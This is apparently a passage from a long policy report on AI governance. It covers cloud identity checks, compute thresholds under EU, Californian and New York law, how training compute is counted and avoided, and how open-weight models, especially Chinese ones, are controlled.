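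These figures are rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They also measure only the money governments take. Identity checks may deter some criminals from using banks, and bank records help solve other crimes. Payments from China, for example, were among the clearest signs of smuggling in the chip cases. Still, the amounts recovered are tiny for a system that covers nearly every bank account in rich countries.

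Part of the trouble is that banks file too many reports. A bank may face a large fine for missing a money launderer but loses little by filing an unnecessary report, so it reports whenever it is in doubt. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators can follow up. The 2024 proposal would have given cloud companies a similar incentive, because it applied to any transaction that "could result" in a covered model and set a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

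Frontier training is harder to split up than laundered money because it needs many linked chips, usually in a few places. A launderer can divide a million dollars into hundreds of ordinary payments with almost no loss, but a developer who spreads 10,000 chips across hundreds of providers makes them much less useful for training. Methods of training across distant sites are reducing that disadvantage. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for at most about 2,000 clusters of 10,000. Five companies owned over 70% of that capacity, and the Department of Commerce found that four large providers dominate the market for rented computing. An agency could therefore learn about most of the very large customers by asking a handful of firms.

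This advantage disappears for smaller runs. A cluster of 757 H100s can repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, and the same world stock of chips could form more than 26,000 such clusters. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons research, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. A cloud company would have much the same difficulty detecting those uses as a bank has detecting suspicious transactions.

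### Cost, competition and privacy

Companies that commented on the Department's plans in 2021 expected substantial costs, and some doubted that the rules would stop hackers skilled enough to avoid identity checks. In response, the Department let each provider design checks to suit its size and risks. It also offered exemptions to providers with strong measures against abuse, but the exemptions would not have covered the reports on training runs.

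The Department of Commerce estimated the rule's total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because the Department was unsure how many firms the rule would affect. The low figure is based on 25 firms and the high one on 1,837, which includes every American telecommunications reseller, although the Department thought most of them did not sell cloud computing. In *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, also expected the rule to reach a fairly narrow set of firms, mainly the best-known cloud companies, some data-centre operators and some core internet services.

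Even the high estimate is about $93,000 per firm, less than the price of three H100s. But it assumes that no firm opens more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year. At the Department's figure of $39 per check, a cloud company that signed up a million foreign customers would spend $39 million on the checks alone.

Some companies also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, particularly if the government could block accounts. That risk is serious for ordinary web hosting, which customers can buy almost anywhere, but smaller for 50,000 linked Nvidia chips. Few foreign companies can supply that many, and those companies now face the Remote Access Rule if their customers are Chinese.

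The privacy objection concerns personal information and trade secrets. A provider would have had to record the internet address, date and time whenever someone accessed or administered a foreign customer's account. Some companies worried that this would conflict with European data-protection law. The Department answered that European law either didn't protect the information or contained an exemption that applied. Providers would have kept the identity records themselves and restricted employees' access to them, and investigators would have requested particular files.

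The training reports, by contrast, would have gone straight to the government. A developer might not want officials to know when it will finish its next model, or to read about years-old security breaches, which the reports would also have had to include. A related worry is that some cloud companies build AI models that compete with their customers' models. But a provider already knows from its own bills how many chips a rival rents, so it would learn little new from a rule based on those bills.

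Many of these objections arise because the proposal tried to catch hackers and large training runs with one set of checks. The Department refused to exempt small providers because a hacker may need only a single rented server. But a frontier developer needs thousands of chips, so a provider that owns only a few hundred can't host its training run. A rule aimed only at large runs could therefore exempt most providers and nearly all customers, and require thorough checks on the few hundred or few thousand customers who rent the largest clusters.

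## Rules triggered by the amount of training compute

Several recent laws put duties on developers instead of cloud companies. Each sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties, and relies on developers to count their own compute.

### Where the lines are

The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer estimates the total before its main training run begins, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act but don't bind the courts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it arrived at the figure. If the estimate is below, the developer must track the total for as long as it keeps improving the model. According to the Commission's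 *General FAQ*, a developer whose model is above the threshold must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers developers that have started a training run of that size as well as those that have finished one. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the most significant duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm ZwillGen writes that these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and report their risk assessments to the state.

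New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report, and those also above the revenue threshold must publish safety protocols. Companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the original act. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of state measures.

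The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold by itself, through a delegated act. California made its threshold harder to change. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that, to meet opponents' objections, legislators removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation. The state's technology department can recommend changes each year but cannot make them. Legislators also dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030, which leaves the state more dependent on what developers choose to report.

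### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and only those weights count toward *N*.

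| Model | Released | *N* | *D* | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Llama's training compute is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator arrived at the same figure for Llama. The two Chinese models are below both thresholds, although DeepSeek-V3 came close to the performance of the leading American models of its time.

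A developer can also count operations from hardware use, as cloud companies could from their usage records, and the two methods can check each other. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. H800 chips running at peak speed would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, so the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> implied by DeepSeek's formula means they ran at about 33% of their peak, which is an ordinary rate. If DeepSeek had performed ten times as many operations as the formula implied, the chips would have had to run at more than three times their peak speed. An outsider can do this arithmetic only if the developer publishes the figures, and developers of closed models usually keep them secret.

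The European Commission accepts any estimate of training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in good faith, just below the threshold, for a run that used 1.28 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This makes the threshold imprecise in practice, but the largest runs are far above even the higher figure.

The total also depends on what the developer has to include:

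| Use of computing | Part of the EU total? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later training of the same model | Yes |
| Writing private training data, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training of other weights that the developer merges into the model | Yes |
| Writing training data that anyone can access | No |
| Training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
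| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. It also can't split a run into stages and call each a new model, because the Commission treats everything after the main run as part of the same model. California's count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

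### Better methods pull the line in two directions

The yearly reductions in the computation that a given ability requires, 3-fold to 60-fold in the estimates that Barnett collects, have very different consequences for a fixed line:

| Yearly reduction | Time until a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP ability needs 10<sup>25</sup> | Time until it needs 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
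| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The top of the range, a 60-fold reduction each year, can't have held for every ability over a long period. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations dates from 2023. Three years of 60-fold reductions would bring it down to about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which a single H100 performs in a day and a half, and nobody has trained a model comparable to the leading ones of 2023 with so little compute. Three years of 3-fold reductions would bring it down to 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is far more plausible. The compute needed for some narrower abilities may well have fallen much faster.

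Even the slow rate is a problem if the threshold is supposed to mark a fixed level of danger. After a few years, a model that could help someone make a weapon can be trained with less compute than the threshold, so the threshold would have to be lowered. Barnett draws this conclusion and warns that regulating by compute would probably stop being feasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

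France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

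I think each side is right about a different purpose. The Act targets models whose abilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", and the Commission says that this level is not fixed. As the leading models improve, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> covers more and more models that are far less capable than they are. The threshold should rise if its purpose is to watch the leading models, but fall if its purpose is to catch any model that can do a certain kind of harm, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

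The Act offers a partial remedy for models that exceed the compute threshold but are less capable than the leading models. The developer may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model lacks the relevant abilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue until the Commission agrees. It can't rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing a risk, not as evidence that there is none.

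### Abilities that the total doesn't show

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is the largest gap in the EU's count. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens of private training data. Writing each token takes about two operations per weight, so this adds 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to the new model's total. If the new model matches DeepSeek-V3 in size and training computation, its total is 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the threshold. That total excludes the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations used to train the first model. A developer that made the trillion tokens public could also exclude the operations used to write them.

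An earlier version of New York's law also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the new model in this example would cost about $5.8 million, so the clause would have applied if the larger model had been above New York's threshold. The amended law omits this clause. The clause would have been hard to enforce against a company that distilled a rival's closed model through paid access, because the state would first have had to prove where the training data came from.

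Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes, counts towards the training total. But a developer can do a lot of it before crossing the EU's threshold. Each token takes about eight operations per weight, two to generate it and six to learn from it. At that rate, a model like DeepSeek-V3 could train on nearly another 23 trillion tokens, about one and a half times as many as in its original training, before it reached the threshold. Outsiders would also struggle to check the total, because developers seldom publish how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

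Rules triggered by training compute don't count the computing a model does when it is used. A model of V3's size performs about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about a hundred times as many operations and may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is the same. Barnett argues that this gap matters less if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of computing per answer, because only large clusters can run it that way and a strict regime would already be monitoring them.

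Finally, a company can start from somebody else's model. In the EU, it then takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a company could use more compute than the EU's threshold to change the model without taking on those duties. The Commission chose a relative test because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It admits that few modifications reach a third today. Removing a model's safeguards would take far less compute than that, though the Commission can still judge unusual cases individually.

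### Has anyone stayed below a line on purpose?

Developers would have done most of this without any law. They distil models because small models are cheaper to run, and they use reinforcement learning because it works. These choices may keep their training compute below a threshold, but a developer is avoiding the rule only if it changes its plans because of the threshold, for instance by ending a run at 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations when more training would have been worthwhile.

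There is no well-documented case of a company limiting a training run to stay under a compute threshold. Economists who study taxes look for "bunching", an unusually large number of people who earn just under the point where a higher rate begins. One could look for the same pattern in training runs, but the published figures allow only a weak test. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's rules. A company trying to stay just under that threshold would probably have come closer to it, and China's shortage of chips is a simpler explanation for the size of these runs. Figures for closed models are mostly outsiders' estimates, which are too rough to show whether a run stopped just short of the threshold.

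Developers also have little reason at present to stay below the thresholds. Neither the EU nor the American states prohibit training above them. A company that crosses one has to write reports and run tests, many of which the leading developers do anyway, while a company that trains with less compute may get a worse product. The incentive to stay below is strongest for a smaller company whose plans already fall near 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, since it might avoid a good deal of legal work by giving up a little performance.

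A treaty that banned larger runs would change these incentives. Scher and Thiergart expect unrestricted large runs to take place in a few large data centres, but they expect violations of a ban to be covert and probably spread over many sites. The lack of avoidance today is therefore poor evidence of how developers would behave under a ban.

### Training across many distant sites

Training over long distances works by letting the sites exchange corrections to the model only rarely, instead of after every step:

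1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on different data for some hundreds of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends the difference to the others, usually in compressed form.
4. All the sites apply the average of the differences, and begin again.

For a model with 100 billion weights, the 200 gigabytes of differences take about 27 minutes to send at one gigabit a second, the speed of a good office connection. If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange results after each one, they spend over 99% of their time waiting. If they exchange results every 500 steps, they wait about 24% of the time, and fourfold compression cuts this to 7%. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

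In the simplest version of the method, each site also needs enough memory for the whole model. Training commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.6 terabytes for this model, which would fill the memory of 20 H100s. This is why Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response. He also lists a smaller maximum size for these clusters, having internet companies watch for suspicious traffic, and intelligence work.

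Public projects are still small. INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, using 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Covenant-72B, one of the largest such runs by spring 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s, the top of Barnett's range for a frontier model, would use about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, some 650 times as much as Covenant-72B. Compute grew eightfold between the two projects, only slightly faster than training runs in general have grown historically. The gap may therefore not be closing quickly, though two projects are weak evidence of a trend.

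These projects mostly show what loosely organised groups can do with the chips they have. A well-funded company could rent ten clusters of 750 H100s, each within the US limit on renting to Chinese customers. Even if it lost a quarter of its time to communication, it could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 52 days. Nobody has publicly shown that infrequent exchanges between clusters work well at that scale, but no law of physics prevents it. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own fast network.

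Splitting a training run across sites doesn't change its legal total. If ten sites each perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations on one model, the developer has to count all 10<sup>25</sup>. Splitting the run only makes it harder for anyone else to notice. For frontier runs, I would call this a future means of evasion, because a developer would still need tens of thousands of untracked chips. It is much closer to being practical for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, but a run of that size is below every current threshold, so the developer has no reason to hide it from these laws.

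### A first filter, and what could supplement it

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they are easy to apply and take effect early. A developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, because it has to reserve the chips. Nearly every company in the world can quickly see that it is far below the threshold and needs to do nothing more. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, while a compute threshold applies before the model exists.

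Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, so one proposal is to adjust it using tests. When a new model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with, say, a third of the computation, an expert panel would lower the threshold accordingly, with a margin for error. This suits a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability. It requires a regulator that can act quickly, which the EU has and California chose not to have.

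Revenue, the test that California and New York added, is easier to verify than computation because large companies have audited accounts. It also keeps the heaviest duties away from universities and small firms. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not what its model can do. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale would escape those duties, however capable its model. New York's earlier test, more than $100 million of spending on computing, would have been better at catching such a laboratory, but it would have weakened as computing prices fell. On H100s, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, but would cost $70 million at $1 an hour, which is below the threshold.

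Testing a model's abilities directly comes closest to the concern behind the rules, but it is expensive, and somebody has to decide which models to test. A test also can't trigger any duty during training unless the developer tests unfinished versions. Most proposals therefore use training compute to select which models to test, and use the test results to determine what should happen to them.

Unlike the American state laws, the EU's rules also let the Commission designate a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and the developer can ask for a review after six months. Designation could catch a distilled model that the compute count misses, and it doesn't depend on the developer's own calculation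 of compute. But officials have to notice the model and assess it, and the developer's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the developer has already published the weights by then, anyone may have a copy.

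## Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. It also gives up controls a closed developer keeps, such as suspending a user's account or correcting a fault for everyone at once. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week somebody had posted them as a torrent, which lets users download a file in pieces from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but anyone who wanted the model could still find it. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download on a connection of one gigabit a second.

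Further training can also remove a published model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost at a few thousand dollars for one leading Chinese model. In their joint report, the committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because users can rename it, adapt it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. According to the committees, replacing a model can take months, while removing the equipment takes years, so the harder task with models is finding the copies.

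Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, and that the best of these come before the weights are published.

### Before release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds the only copies, and it is a known company with offices, staff and chips. To defy its own government, it would have to move abroad or leak the model anonymously, and an anonymous leak would bring it neither customers nor credit. Governments therefore have plenty of power to stop domestic developers from publishing, and they have used it very differently.

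The AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the US list of export-controlled items. According to Mondaq, exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of closed models trained on 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have sent such weights to most of the world without a licence, but not to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Published weights would have needed no licence, even though laboratories in China could download them.

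The Bureau of Industry and Security made this exemption because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-documented open model at the time, was trained with only 38% of the threshold computing power. The Bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

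The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. Their developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for regulators and for companies that build on a model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. Some recent Chinese licences would probably fail this test, because they require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

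The exemption ends when a model counts as posing systemic risk. Several of the duties that then apply make little sense for an open model. Its developer must protect the weights from theft, which is pointless after publication, and report serious incidents, which it may never hear about. The important duties are to assess and reduce the risks before release. The Act doesn't expressly ban publication, but a developer may have to withhold the weights if it can't reduce a serious risk any other way.

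China may soon control publication more tightly than either. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays the details from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), and the world's ten most capable models. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology, but could offer a restricted model abroad through an app or programming interface. The American rule was nearly the reverse, since it controlled closed weights but not published ones.

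According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and received the right to publish models and license them abroad. Neither company has confirmed this. If it is true, Beijing intends to keep approving many releases, and the system's effect will depend on which ones Beijing refuses.

Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The timing suggests government pressure played a part, though Alibaba also has a commercial reason to charge for its best model. Leaving material about attacks out of the training data is harder to undo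 than teaching a finished model to refuse requests. However, Xiaojian Li, who founded a Chinese AI safety company, says no method removes the risk completely.

The United States can't order Moonshot not to publish, but it can make the next model harder to train. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing people familiar with the companies' plans, reports that Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. It adds that the Remote Access Rule could push the release into early 2027 or later, and that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship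 Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mostly slows intermediate versions, while limits on rented chips slow the large training runs needed for new flagships.

These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and a company running late has an obvious reason to blame the US government. Still, a six-month delay would be a larger effect than any American rule has had on a model after publication.

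### Could the United States forbid publication?

American opponents of a ban often cite the fight over encryption in the 1990s. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so customs officials investigated for about three years whether he had exported PGP without a licence. They closed the case in 1996 without charges. Supporters had found that the export rules didn't apply to printed books, so they published PGP's source code (the program as programmers write it) on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program.

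Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour. The panel held that cryptographers express ideas in source code, and that requiring them to get a licence before publishing it was a prior restraint on speech, which the First Amendment almost never allows. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

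In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. But it said code also performs tasks, so judges must weigh the speech against interests such as national security. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. Because that question was left open and the opinion in the other case has no binding force, the two cases are weaker precedents than they often sound.

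Applying them to weights would mean extending them. People don't write weights as they write source code, and they can't read them in the ordinary sense. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not decide the status of a program's machine-readable form, which weights resemble more closely. Printing the weights as a book wouldn't work either, because a model with 500 billion weights would fill 500 million pages at a thousand numbers a page.

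On the other side, researchers learn from weights by examining and altering them, and the First Amendment also protects expression without words, such as instrumental music. An American user may have a First Amendment claim even if the developer is in Beijing. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it.

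Courts could treat weights as speech and still allow the government to regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. The same reasoning could support a ban on publishing models that tests show to have dangerous hacking ability. It would be much harder to defend a ban on models that express Chinese political views, or a system that let officials delay any release indefinitely. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on weights, so a ban on publication now could lead to years of litigation with an uncertain result.

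### Websites, clouds, users and criminals

Once the weights are public, a government can still act against the site that hosts the file. The best-known host, the American company Hugging Face, would presumably obey an order to remove a model. But such an order is easy to evade, because the same file can be on a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or in a torrent, within hours. A stranger's copy might contain malicious changes, but a user can check for them by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the one the developer published. DoorDash, the food delivery company, already validates model files this way, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

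Cloud companies that serve a model to the public are easier to control. They need thousands of chips for a popular model, they have a lot to lose, and the largest are American. Many businesses prefer to use open models through these companies. Airbnb, for example, says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. If the government made those providers liable for harm the models cause, most would probably drop them.

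A customer could then run its own copy. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, which cost about $280,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour each. Airbnb could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a start-up, which might turn to a cheap foreign service instead. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, has warned that scaring the big cloud companies away from Chinese models would push start-ups to "sketchier providers". To stop customers from running private copies on rented chips, a cloud company would have to know what software each one was using.

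Governments can enforce rules against firms that use models if those firms are large, regulated or dependent on government contracts. Violations are hard to detect, however, because a model's origin may not be apparent in the finished product. For example, Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. But a contractor that falsely certifies that its product contains no Chinese model risks losing its federal business, and under US fraud law it may owe three times the government's loss. Few companies would risk that to save money on a model. The threat is much weaker for a firm that sells nothing to the government.

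Finally, the law can be enforced against the person who misuses the model. Hacking and making weapons are crimes whatever the tool, so no new law is needed, but the police have to find the offender. Researchers at CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The two House committees also describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The developer of a closed model may notice such activity and can cut off the account. A hacker with a private copy leaves no records with any AI company, so investigators have only the traces on the victims' networks. Even good traces may not lead to an arrest if the attacker is in a country that won't cooperate.

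### The American dispute over Chinese models

American officials had been considering action against Chinese open models since at least 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department drafted rules that summer but that advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. Moonshot revived the issue in July 2026 by publishing Kimi K3, which rivalled top American systems. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips and distilling American models. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

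According to Axios, the options included putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, issuing security warnings, tightening procurement rules, and making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says the Entity List option would effectively block American access to the developers' technology. That seems to be a mistake, because the list restricts what others may send to a company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu is already on the list, and Americans can still download its models. A listing could make it harder for a developer to get chips for its next model, which would probably be more useful.

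*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several agencies approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November, the Commerce Department did blacklist Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, alongside Megaspeed, but over chip diversion rather than published weights, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips.

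Technology companies objected to the proposed restrictions, and many signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later added their names. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most signatories have a business interest in open models. Microsoft and Google, for instance, sell access to them. The same article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, whose low prices threaten their sales. The companies' positions are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the models are.

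On 4 August the White House told leading developers how it would run a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested, while Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American open-weight models were exempt. These reports can both be right, because Xinhua's sources said the programme covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. They added that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check these accounts against it.

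The exemption leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. However, the programme was voluntary, and Moonshot was unlikely to give the US government an unreleased model. Exempting American open models is harder to justify, since Meta and Nvidia publish weights and the government could easily approach them.

By December the government had mainly limited what its own agencies could use. In an order dated 24 July that became public in October, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*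 (2026) reports that they include the storage of users' data in China and security flaws in the company's iPhone app. An agency that ran a downloaded copy of a model on its own isolated server would avoid both problems. The department also warned that the models might contain malware, but the research it cited was about the app. The order does not affect private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026).

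Other measures were still at earlier stages:

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order against DeepSeek | Civilian federal agencies | In force |
| Ban on models from at least ten Chinese developers, in the Senate's defence bill | Defense Department | Final text of the bill not yet released |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and in effect their software suppliers | Introduced on 1 October |
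| Public disclosure of Chinese models | American companies that use them | Under discussion |
| Liability for hosting | American cloud companies | An option reported in July |

Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the Senate's ban would also cover "derivative models", including any made by fine-tuning a banned model, distilling it or merging it with others. This is meant to stop a supplier from renaming Kimi and selling it to the Pentagon. A supplier could also break the ban unknowingly, because a company that buys training data may not know which model wrote it. Congressional leaders had not released the final bill by 4 December, according to Eastland, so it was unclear whether the ban on Chinese models had survived.

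Under the milder disclosure plan, companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. China's commerce ministry had already called the federal ban discriminatory and threatened unspecified measures in response, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

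### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a government kept a dangerous closed model off the market in January, an open model of similar ability would probably appear between May and August. A rule that covers only closed models therefore delays the spread of an ability by roughly four to seven months.

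The two House committees argue that the gap has closed in critical areas. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that nobody should still assume a safe lag of six months. But five months is only slightly shorter than six and well within the institute's range. The comparison with Mythos Preview also comes from a competitor of Zhipu. The US standards agency, NIST, found only that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open model so far. Kimi K3, released only weeks earlier, was far behind the leading Western models on cyber tests.

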